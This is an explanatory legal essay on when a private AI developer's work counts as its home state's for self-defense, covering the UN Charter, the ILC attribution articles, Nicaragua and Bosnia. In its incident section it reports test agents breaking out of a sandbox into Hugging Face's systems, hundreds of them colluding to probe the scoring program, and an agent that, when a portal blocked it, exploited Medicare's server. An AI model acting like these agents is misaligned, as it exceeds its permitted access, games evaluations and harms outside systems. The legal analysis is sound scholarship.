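# When a Private AI Developer's Work Counts as Its Home State's Under the Law of Self-Defense

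## Why private ownership matters to a claim of self-defense

International law allows a state to use force in self-defense only against an armed attack and, on the traditional view, only against a state that committed one. A state acts through its soldiers, ministers and agencies. When the people behind a danger work for a private company, lawyers have to ask whether their conduct counts as the state's, a question they call attribution. Governments and courts have argued for decades about attribution in cases involving guerrillas and militias. The question now arises for artificial intelligence because private companies build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day), and some writers on strategy expect rival states to sabotage that work and describe the sabotage as self-defense.

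### The ban on force and the exception for self-defense

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, bars members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban covers more than war. Nolte and Randelzhofer's *Article 51* (2012), a commentary on the Charter's self-defense clause, counts only two exceptions that still have effect: Security Council measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, and self-defense. *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen for the Lieber Institute, adds the consent of the affected state. Consent could matter for AI because a home state might invite foreign help against a company it could no longer stop, and the helping state would then not need to claim self-defense.

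Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". The defending state must immediately report its measures to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, also limits self-defense to force that is necessary and proportionate.

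The term "armed attack" is narrower than "use of force" in Article 2(4). The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, reserves it for grave uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Nolte and Randelzhofer conclude that a state that suffers a smaller unlawful use of force may not respond with force across the border, though they admit this looks counter-intuitive at first. The state may use force on its own soil, respond by peaceful means, or go to the Security Council. They defend this restriction on the ground that a forcible reply to a frontier incident can escalate into war. Critics object that it leaves the victim without effective protection whenever the Council fails to act, and some would allow limited forcible responses below the threshold. Judge Bruno Simma took that position in a separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case, but the court has kept to the requirement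 of an armed attack.

A state that invokes self-defense over an AI system therefore has to show an armed attack or, in the view of many states, an imminent one. A wrong, a risk or a hostile intention is not enough. The state also has to show whose attack it is.

### Private conduct and the Articles on State Responsibility

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of others who act on its behalf, but not for private conduct as such. It does not become responsible for what a person or company does merely because the person is its national or lives on its territory, or because the company is incorporated under its laws. This rule limits responsibility to what the state does as an organization and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

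An incident in 1923 shows how the rule works. Killers on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations put the legal questions to a group of jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. Under this test, the murder remained a private act, and Greece was responsible only for any neglect of its own.

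When a company trains a dangerous model, the training is not an act of its home state merely because the company is incorporated and headquartered there and employs its nationals. The state may still commit a separate wrong if it does nothing.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gave these rules their modern form in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the General Assembly noted in Resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat their attribution rules as customary international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Neither condition implies the other, so a finding that a government lab trained a model would establish that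 the training was the state's act, but not whether it was lawful.

Five of the Articles could bear on a developer:

- **Article 4:** the state answers for its organs, from ministries and armies to local authorities.
- **Article 5:** it answers for a person or company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while that person or company acts in that capacity.
- **Article 8:** it answers for persons who in fact act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.
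- **Article 9:** it answers for persons who exercise governmental authority because the official authorities are absent or have failed, in circumstances that call for someone to do so.
- **Article 11:** it answers for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Two more rules, on organs that one state lends to another and on insurrections, have little to do with AI companies. Article 7 matters more. It makes a state answer for its organs, and for bodies with governmental authority, even when they exceed their powers or disobey instructions. If staff at a government laboratory started a forbidden training run in the course of their official work, the run would still count as the state's act. Unless a special rule applies, conduct that falls under none of the Articles is not the state's.

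Attribution under this scheme does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the last step. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. If a state organ fields the system, Article 4 settles attribution. Article 8 becomes relevant only if the deployment runs through a non-state actor. Although the software's autonomy changes little, attribution to a state can therefore depend on who fields the system.

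### Reparation and the target of defensive force

Attribution determines which state owes reparation for a wrong and, on the traditional view, against which state the victim may use defensive force. Suppose a developer in state A loses control of a system, which then wrecks state B's power grid. A owes B reparation if the developer's conduct is attributable to A and breaches a duty A owes to B. To justify bombing A's military installations, B must show both that the conduct is attributable to A and that it amounted to an armed attack. Many wrongs that require reparation, such as breaking a trade agreement, fall far below that threshold.

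The traditional view that self-defense requires an attack by a state rests on the structure of the Charter. Article 2(4) bans states from using force against one another. If self-defense is an exception to that ban, it frees the victim from a duty it owes to another state, and only an attack by that other state would seem to free it. Lawyers who hold this view then borrow the Articles on State Responsibility to decide when a private group's attack counts as a state's, usually with the demanding control test from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment.

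Opponents point out that Article 51 requires the victim to be a member of the UN but does not specify who the attacker must be. They also argue that the two bodies of law serve different purposes. The law of responsibility assigns the consequences of a past breach, while the law on the use of force sets the conditions under which a state may fight and must be applied while an attack is under way. The drafters of the Articles wrote their attribution rules for questions of responsibility, not to define the state for every legal purpose. If those narrow rules also govern self-defense, a state attacked by an independent armed group cannot lawfully respond with force, however grave the attack.

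There are still good reasons to use a single test. A state that claims self-defense judges its own case, often in haste and on secret evidence, and no court can undo a strike as it can revise an award of damages. A looser test for force than for reparation would also have the odd result that B could bomb A over an attack for which A, as far as attribution goes, would owe B nothing. Those who want separate tests can answer that B should target the private attacker and not A's own forces, but states and scholars also dispute that. Others rely on the UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression, under which a state's "substantial involvement" in sending armed groups abroad can make the attack the state's own. They disagree about whether that phrase is a rule of attribution or part of the meaning of armed attack.

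The Charter protects a company's buildings even when they are privately owned. A missile that hits a private datacenter in A lands on A's territory, so A can invoke Article 2(4) whoever owns the datacenter. Syria and Lebanon have complained in similar terms about strikes on armed groups within their borders. Private ownership therefore weakens B's claim that A attacked first, but it does not weaken A's complaint about the strike.

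### Sabotage proposals and the companies they would hit

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for sabotage. It describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it nears completion. They fear that the state might keep control of a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to subdue everyone else, or that it might lose control of the system and endanger all states. The rivals' responses could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on datacenters or power plants. Further escalation could bring physical strikes on datacenters, which the paper describes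 as likely unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe states acting against "states' AI projects". Yet they also report that powerful corporations finance the existing efforts to build superintelligence, and their advice on espionage concerns the messaging software and phones used at companies. Treating the work of a company in a rival state as that state's own project may be harmless for a strategist, since a datacenter is equally dangerous whoever owns it, but a lawyer has to justify doing so.

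The gap is wider in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM. A group led by Iskander Rehman at the research organization RAND had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". The UN Charter's test for self-defense, however, is an armed attack, not an act of war. Their evidence that a dangerous race is coming also includes remarks by two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. A legal adviser would ask at what point a chief executive's research plans became United States policy.

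Critics of MAIM also often picture two governments facing each other. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, treats the governments of the United States and China as the parties. It adds that private firms drive AI development and that governments may let them proceed for fear of losing the race. But the attribution rules do not list permission alone as a ground for treating a firm's conduct as the state's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), another critique, more carefully describes frontier projects as "potentially state-backed". *Refining MAIM* also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international halt to frontier development, whose signatories would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement. A treaty does not bind a state that never joined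 it, so such a strike would still need a legal basis in the UN Charter.

"Attribution" has two meanings in this debate. When Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on attribution, they mean that deterrence can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. Attribution in the legal sense concerns whether the developer's conduct is also the home state's.

Not every measure against a rival's AI development needs to be justified as self-defense. In their Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen think it unlikely that poisoning the data on which a rival trains its models would amount to a use of force. If so, a state that did only that would not need Article 51, though other rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention, might still prohibit it. A physical strike would need to be justified as self-defense, but Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI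 is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. If they are right, a claim of self-defense against development alone fails before the question of attribution arises.

Most of the precedents in this literature come from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program, and Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American preemption of Iran's nuclear development. Governments ran those programs, as Iraq's government ran the one at Osirak, where Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in 1981. Israel claimed self-defense, and the Security Council condemned the raid. The legal dispute was over whether a reactor that had not yet produced a weapon could justify force at all. Nobody had to argue that the reactor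 was Iraq's, because a state's own nuclear program falls under the rule on state organs.

A state that claims self-defense against a private AI developer faces the difficulty Israel faced over Osirak, and must also attribute the developer's work to its home state. The home government could remove the attribution problem by running the work itself. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended such a plan, a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this project would provoke hostile countermeasures. It would also make the work attributable to the United States, so rivals would only have to argue that building the system was an attack.

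## What is being attributed: building a model, losing control of it, or attacking with it

Lawyers can attribute only conduct to a state, such as an order, a launch, a break-in, or a failure to act, and a danger is not conduct. A government that fears a foreign AI system therefore has to identify something that someone has done or is about to do before it can ask whether that conduct counts as the home state's. The conduct could be training the model, losing control of it, or using it to attack.

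### Training a model

If the home state's defense ministry trains the model itself, in its own datacenter and with its own staff, the training is easy to attribute to the state because a ministry is a state organ. The training would still not be a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains that the ban in Article 2(4) depends on effects. Armed force requires a weapon, which may be a missile, malware or an AI-enabled system, that causes harm against or within another state. Death, injury and physical damage plainly count. A growing number of governments would add cyber operations that cause non-physical harm comparable to that of a conventional attack, and Buchan agrees, giving disabled networks and deleted data as examples. A few, including Norway, would also count sabotage that causes widespread economic damage, but he considers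 this too broad. A training run causes none of these harms, since it only uses electricity and produces a large file of numbers on the developer's own machines.

Buchan takes a similar view of conduct much closer to an attack. He holds that a state that sends troops or a military AI system into another country does not use force until they cause harm, though it may be making an unlawful threat. Some commentators disagree about troops, and point out that the 1974 Definition of Aggression covers soldiers who overstay their host's permission. Buchan also finds that states do not treat planting attack tools in another state's networks as force, whatever the scale of the intrusion. A model that has never left its developer's servers is further from a use of force than malware already planted in a foreign power station.

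A state could therefore prove that its rival's government owned, ordered and ran the whole project and still have no armed attack to respond to, which Article 51 requires for self-defense. It might have other complaints, but they would not meet that requirement. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can incur responsibility before deployment if it fails to ensure that its military AI complies with its international obligations from the design stage. Such a breach obliges the state to stop, make reparation and, where appropriate, promise not to repeat it. A government that announced it would use the finished model to subdue its neighbors might also be making an unlawful threat of force.

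### An imminent attack needs an attacker

Supporters of a strike can reply that a state does not have to wait until it is attacked. The classic statement comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept a right to act against an imminent armed attack on roughly those terms. Others hold that the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 exclude that right.

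Some lawyers have loosened Webster's test to ask whether the victim is about to lose its last effective chance to stop the attack, even if the attack is some way off. A state might then argue that nobody could resist a rival armed with superintelligence, so the state's last chance to stop an attack comes before the rival's training run ends.

This argument about timing is serious, but it assumes that somebody has already decided to attack and begun to prepare. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, argues that if the Americans had found the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in December 1941, they could lawfully have sunk them at sea, because the fleet had set out to attack. Nobody would say the same of the shipyards that had built the carriers years before. A training run resembles the shipyards, so a state would need evidence of a plan to justify striking it,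 such as an order, a list of targets, or a unit getting ready to run the model against them.

Attribution then depends on who is planning the attack. If a government intends to take over a company's model and use it to disarm its rivals, the state will be the attacker, and the conduct to attribute is the coming attack. It hardly matters who trained the model. A missile attack by an army is a state attack even if a private company made the missile, and thieves who fire a missile from a state arsenal don't thereby carry out a state attack. Private ownership does affect the evidence, though, because a government that has no access to a company's model, and no arrangement for getting it, is not about to attack with it. If the company's own executives are planning the attack, the victim has to tie them to the state or claim a right to act against the company alone.

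The anticipatory argument is weaker when the fear is that a developer will lose control of its system, because such a developer has no plan to attack anyone. An accident might do more damage than most wars without being an attack by anyone. A state might respond that the AI system itself would be the attacker, with a plan of its own. That argument would work only if international law treated a machine's acts as conduct in its own right.

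### A system that acts against its developer's wishes

The International Law Commission in effect ruled out attributing a program's own conduct to a state. In its commentary on Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, it explained that an act of the state must involve some action or omission by a human being or a group. The attribution rules depend on relationships that people can have and a program does not, such as holding an office, receiving an order or owing a duty. Lawyers therefore treat a program much like a missile or a guard dog, and ask who made it, who released it and who was supposed to be supervising it.

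Boutin gives a technical reason for the same approach. AI remains the product of human choices, since programmers specify the goals and values a system is trained against, and its design requirements determine how it interacts with its operators. She also lists features that make those choices hard to trace. Developers often cannot explain a model's output, the model may behave unexpectedly, and it works too fast for a supervisor to follow. People with formal power to reject its recommendations tend to accept them. These features make it hard to decide which person was at fault, but they make less difference to attribution, which depends on whom those people were working for.

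An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision. One engineer might set its task, another give it internet access, a third switch off some safeguards for a test, and a fourth be responsible for reading the logs. If the agent breaks into a foreign network, investigators may never establish which of the four made the decisive mistake. If all four work for a private company, the act can still be traced to the company, but not through them to its home state, as it could be if they worked for a government laboratory. A private company's home state becomes involved only through the state's own officials, such as one who set the task or a regulator who ignored a danger that the state had a duty to prevent.

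### Whether force requires intention

A state whose system has misbehaved will say that it never meant to use force. Most writers who have considered the point think this would be a good defense. Buchan disagrees, and begins by separating three meanings of intention that they tend to treat as one. The table compares these meanings with his test in cases where state A operates the system.

| What happens | Specific intent: A must hit the target it chose | Hostile intent: A must mean to use force against the state it hits | General intent: A must mean to use force against somebody | Buchan: A must have had reason to expect the harm |
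|---|---|---|---|---|
| A aims at one building in state B and hits another | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach if foreseeable |
| A aims at B and hits state C | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach if foreseeable |
| A's spying software wipes B's data by mistake | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if foreseeable |

Christian Henderson and Olivier Corten, leading writers on the use of force, are among those who argue that a use of force requires hostile intent. Supporters of this view rely partly on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war as an instrument of national policy and which they treat as the forerunner of Article 2(4). They add that Article 2(4) also bans threats, and that nobody threatens force by accident. They also argue that force is an extreme form of prohibited intervention in other states' affairs, that such intervention requires coercion, and that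 unintentional coercion makes little sense. Buchan replies that the Charter bans force in general, not only war, that a threat and a use of force can have different elements within the same article, and that force concerns violence, which need not coerce anyone.

Both sides also cite the May 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft hit the embassy because its crew had an outdated map. China protested at the violation of its sovereignty but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Supporters of a hostile intent requirement infer that China saw no such breach, because the Americans had meant to bomb Yugoslavia. Buchan notes that China told the Security Council that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq spoke of a violation of the Charter.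 But none of the three mentioned the ban on force, as Buchan admits, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

Buchan has better evidence in what governments have published about cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to "expected" effects. None of the national statements he reviews makes intention a condition, but most do not mention it, and a government that leaves intention out of a general statement has not necessarily rejected it. In 2012, the United States listed intent among the factors it would weigh. Buchan's practical argument is stronger. Victims can rarely prove what a foreign government intended, so requiring that proof would excuse many of the accidents that AI systems are likely to cause.

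### How causation limits responsibility

Without a requirement of intention, Buchan relies on causation to limit a state's liability for what its systems do. The first part of his test is factual, and it is met if the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct. A state clearly meets it when its surveillance drone crashes on a village, since there would have been no crash had the state not sent the drone. The test fails when causes overlap. If several states each disable the same communications network at the same time, each can say that the network would have gone down anyway.

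The second part is whether the harm was too remote for the law to hold the state responsible. Governments have used different standards. Norway looks at whether the harm was direct, and the United States asks whether a cyber operation "proximately" results in the harm. Buchan prefers to ask what a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen. If a drone crashes in a storm that was forecast, the state that sent it is responsible for the damage, but not if the storm could not have been foreseen. Taking precautions does not by itself excuse a state. One that plants a virus in the closed network of a nuclear plant can take every care to keep it there and still be responsible when a technician lets it out, because viruses are known to escape. But if a hacker takes over a well-tested and well-secured system, that breaks the chain of causation between the state and the harm.

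This standard is demanding for AI. If a state deploys a system without enough testing to predict its behavior, Buchan would treat almost everything it does as foreseeable. He includes even software built only to copy data that deletes files or shuts down networks on its own, although he doubts that current systems are that advanced. Critics object that practically anything is foreseeable, so the test has no limit. Buchan answers that it is limited to what a reasonable state would expect. With AI agents, much will depend on how specifically the harm is described, because it is far easier to foresee that an agent will do something unwanted than that it will shut down a hospital.

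None of this turns a company's conduct into its home state's. Buchan writes about states that deploy AI systems, and leaves aside whether the ban on force binds private actors at all. He also separates attribution from causation, asking first whether the state acted and only then what its action caused. Licensing a training run would be the home state's own act, but on Buchan's account it would not be armed force, even if the resulting harm was foreseeable, because armed force requires the use of a weapon.

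Even if Buchan is right about Article 2(4), an accident may fall short of an armed attack. In its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed a missile and mines specifically at American ships, and treated the lack of proof as a weakness in the American claim of self-defense. On the court's approach, a state might owe reparation for an accidental use of force without giving the victim a right to strike back. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, puts more weight on results. It would count all reasonably foreseeable effects in deciding whether an operation is grave enough to be an armed attack.

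### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

An incident in July 2026 shows what a loss of control looks like in practice. During a test of their hacking abilities, agents run by OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, described an agent that found a vulnerability, adapted, obtained credentials and moved through several systems in pursuit of its task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI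 did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20, about a week after the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

An OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government system in June, though the company noticed only later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance program. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files,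 and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of past agent activity. On September 10, it notified the Australian agency that runs the portal by emailing an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia had voiced its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor".

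The government handled the breach as a failure by a company and a possible crime. It set up a taskforce and asked the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, to help with a forensic investigation. The taskforce was also to consider whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and Albanese raised the possibility of a police referral, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. These include mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, which the government is to consider, and options for a failure-to-prevent criminal offense, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that ministers also planned a dedicated regulator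 with power to impose significant penalties.

In their reported remarks, Albanese and Marles criticized OpenAI, though officials or scholars may also have blamed the United States, in private or in print. Australia's response still suggests that it did not think another state had attacked it. A taskforce, a possible police referral and a new regulator are measures a government uses against a company, and a government would be expected to respond to another state's attack with more than a complaint to a chief executive.

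Neither incident was close to being an armed attack. The Medicare agent looked at aggregate statistics and file names and left a test file. Even the governments that accept non-physical harm as force have in mind effects comparable to a conventional attack's, and an armed attack has to be graver still. The agents at Hugging Face did more, but the accounts describe them breaking in and stealing credentials, not destroying anything. Hugging Face is also an American company. Article 51 protects states, and when one American company's agents break into another, it is hard to identify a foreign state that could claim to be the victim.

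OpenAI ran both tests for its own purposes, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an American official ordered or supervised them. OpenAI's defense, that its models "took actions we did not intend", would matter to those who require hostile intent, but it would not satisfy Buchan if the actions were foreseeable. The Medicare agent, which had a research task and turned to hacking when the portal blocked it, came close to the case he expected in the future. A developer that now gives a similar agent internet access without safeguards will find it hard to call another break-in unforeseeable. But this would be the developer's foresight, and it would count against the United States only if the developer's conduct were already attributable to the United States.

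Suppose the agent had instead disabled hospital computers across Australia and patients had died. The harm might then be on the scale of an armed attack. Australia would still have to address the fact that no one intended an attack, and show that a test run by a private company for its own purposes was an act of the United States.

### Deliberate use by the developer or a customer

When somebody deliberately uses a model to attack, attribution depends on who used it. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate warned that AI was helping criminals and state-sponsored hackers to attack on a greater scale than before, and named China, Russia and North Korea as countries whose hackers had targeted Australia or its allies. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, the agency mentioned the "unintended actions of AI agents" separately, as a new source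 of danger. If Russian intelligence officers used an American company's model to shut down a foreign power grid, the attack would be attributed to Russia rather than to the United States, where the company built the model.

The customer may also be the home state. When its armed forces use a company's model in an attack, the attack is the state's, because soldiers are state organs. This does not make the company's other work the state's, any more than an air force's use of a jet makes the manufacturer's next design a government act. But a rival state that fears an attack would have some of the evidence it could not get from a training run, because a military that has the model and is preparing to use it against particular targets may well have a plan.

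Attribution matters most if the developer's own executives order an attack. They might direct their model to cripple another country's banks and power stations, for profit or to gain power. The victim state could then show intent, a weapon and perhaps enough damage to qualify as an armed attack. The attack is also the home state's if the executives acted on their government's instructions or under its effective control. If they acted for themselves, the victim has suffered a private attack and needs a legal basis for using force against a company on another state's territory.

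An outside government can also be responsible for what a company's system does. Buchan considers a state that tricks another state's drone into attacking the wrong target. In his view, the interfering state is a cause of the harm because any reasonable state would have known that force would follow. His reasoning bears on the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If a state's agents tampered with a foreign company's training run, and the damaged model then wrecked a power grid in a third country, the tampering would be an act of the sabotaging state's own organs. That state could be the only one to have used force, if a reasonable state would have foreseen the result.

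## When a developer is legally part of the state

If a developer's executives order an attack on a foreign country, the victim would much rather show that the company is part of its home state than that the government ordered the attack. Such orders are secret and easy to deny. Once a body counts as part of the state, everything it does in its official capacity counts as the state's conduct, including acts no minister knew about.

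A developer can be legally part of its home state because that state's law makes it an organ. It can also be an organ in fact, if it depends so completely on the state that it is independent in name only. A developer that remains separate from the state can still act as the state when it uses governmental powers that the law has given it.

### State organs

A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, whatever their function or rank. This rule appears in Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. The International Court of Justice called it a cornerstone of the law of state responsibility in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), its judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia. To decide whether a body is a state organ, lawyers look first at domestic law. A defense ministry, an army's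 cyber command and a research institute inside a ministry all qualify.

Domestic law can add to the list of organs but cannot shorten it. Article 4 provides that an organ "includes" whatever has that status under domestic law, so a state is still responsible for its police even if its constitution makes them independent of the executive. An organ's commercial acts also count as acts of the state, so a ministry acts as the state when it rents cloud computing, just as it does when it orders an air strike.

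Many national laboratories in the United States are not straightforward examples of state bodies. The Department of Energy owns its laboratories but pays outside organizations to run nearly all of them. Since 2018, a company formed by two university systems and the nonprofit Battelle has managed Los Alamos and employed the scientists there. The original Manhattan Project had a similar structure. The army was in charge, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford. A "Manhattan Project" for AI could be organized this way too. The department's own decisions would plainly be acts of the United States, but attributing the contractor's work to the United States would have to rest on the contractor's legal powers or the department's instructions.

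A government salary does not by itself make someone an organ of the state. Bosnia argued that officers of the Bosnian Serb army, including its commander Ratko Mladić, were really Yugoslav officers because Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro) paid their salaries and handled their promotions. The International Court of Justice accepted that Yugoslavia had paid some of them, but not that this settled their status. The president of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, had appointed them to their commands, and they were subordinate to its leaders. Without evidence to the contrary, the court presumed that their orders came from those leaders. On this reasoning, an engineer who is paid by the government but works under an AI company's managers does not make the company's work the government's.

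The court was equally strict about the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit present in the Srebrenica area in 1995. Two intercepted messages described them as a unit of Serbia's interior ministry. Serbia replied that the senders were Bosnian Serb police officials, and the court noted that neither message was addressed to Belgrade. It also held that the unit's status in mid-1995 was decisive, whatever a 1991 decree might have provided. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Vice-President Al-Khasawneh complained in dissent that his colleagues had dismissed a statement by Serbia's own ministers as merely political. The ministers had issued it after a video showed Scorpions executing Muslim prisoners. His criticism has force, but a state would have to satisfy the majority's approach, under which a politician does not make a company a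 state organ by calling it "our national AI lab".

### Complete dependence

A state could avoid Article 4 by having a body with no official status carry out its unlawful acts. The International Court of Justice addressed this possibility in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua called them mercenaries whom the United States had recruited, organized, paid and commanded. If they had no real autonomy, all their offenses would count as acts of the United States.

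The court asked whether the contras depended so heavily on the United States, and were so firmly under its control, that they were equivalent to an organ of the United States. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the main contra force. It did not find that the United States had created the rebellion, since members of the old regime's National Guard and other opponents had begun fighting before it became involved.

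The contras were not completely dependent on the United States, because they kept fighting after October 1984, when Congress no longer authorized military aid. The court thought they probably had been completely dependent in the first years of American support, but this was not enough to decide the matter. In May 1983 a congressional intelligence committee had described the contras as an independent force that the United States could control only by cutting off aid. The court accepted that the threat of a cutoff created a potential for control, and looked for proof that the United States had used it. It found no clear evidence of control "in all fields", and so did not treat the contras as an organ of the United States.

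In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice restated the test. A body without official status counts as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. The court explained that states could otherwise escape responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence was "purely fictitious". It added that treating such a body as an organ must be exceptional.

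The Bosnian Serb army failed the test even though it could not have carried out its most important operations without Belgrade's support. The court accepted that political, military and logistical ties had been very close in earlier years and were still powerful in July 1995, when the army's troops committed the massacres at Srebrenica. But Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders had by then disagreed over strategy. The judges took this as evidence of a "qualified, but real, margin of independence", which was enough to rule out complete dependence.

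The complete dependence test is strict because a state would answer for everything a group that passed it did as part of the state, with no need to connect any particular act to an official. Hardly any armed group would probably pass, since armed groups often quarrel with the states that support them. But a victim who can prove that officials ordered or controlled the operation in question does not need to show complete dependence.

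An ordinary frontier developer falls far short of this standard. It has private investors and paying customers, and its managers decide what to build. Suppose a developer gets all its chips, electricity and datacenter space from the government, which could close it within a week. It would be in roughly the same position as the contras in the early 1980s, highly dependent on a patron with great potential for control. A foreign state would still have to show that officials used this leverage across the company's work, by choosing its managers, setting its research agenda and deciding what it released. One serious dispute in which the company acted against the government's wishes might defeat the claim.

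The test would cover a front company. If an intelligence agency set up an AI start-up, picked its directors, supplied all its money and computers, and assigned its tasks, the start-up's conduct would count as the state's even though it was incorporated as a private company.

### Companies with governmental powers

Article 5 covers bodies that exercise governmental authority without being state organs. It applies only if the law gave the body some governmental power and the body was using that power when it did the thing complained of.

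The International Law Commission illustrates the second condition with a railway company that has police powers. An arrest of a passenger by the company's officers is an act of the state, but selling tickets or buying rolling stock is not. The Commission's other examples include private firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks.

The Commission did not define "governmental". It thought the meaning would vary with a society's history and traditions, and that lawyers should look at the content of the powers, how the body received them, their purpose, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. But it did require that the law specifically authorize the conduct as an exercise of public authority. Permitting an activity as part of general regulation is not enough, so a license to train a frontier model does not make the licensee a public authority.

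### Why state ownership is not enough

International law generally presumes that a state-owned company is separate from the state. As Baetens (2021) explains, such a company has its own legal personality, so its home state in principle does not answer for its conduct unless there is reason to disregard that separate personality. In its commentary, the International Law Commission applies the same rule even to a company that the state created by a special law. The company's conduct becomes the state's if the company exercises governmental authority, or if the state uses its ownership to direct the company toward a particular result. The Commission mentions a case in which a state-owned company's seizure of property was not attributable to the state, because nobody had proved that the government used its shares to cause the seizure.

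Most of the detailed law comes from arbitrations between foreign investors and the states they invested in. In Maffezini v. Spain (2000), an Argentine businessman sued over a failed chemical plant in Galicia. His partner was SODIGA, a regional development company mostly owned by public bodies. At the jurisdiction stage, the tribunal considered SODIGA's ownership, control and purpose. It held that state ownership created a rebuttable presumption that the company was a state entity. Viñuales, in *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, finds this reasoning debatable and reports that later tribunals overwhelmingly follow the Commission's rules, under which state ownership of a separate company creates no such presumption.

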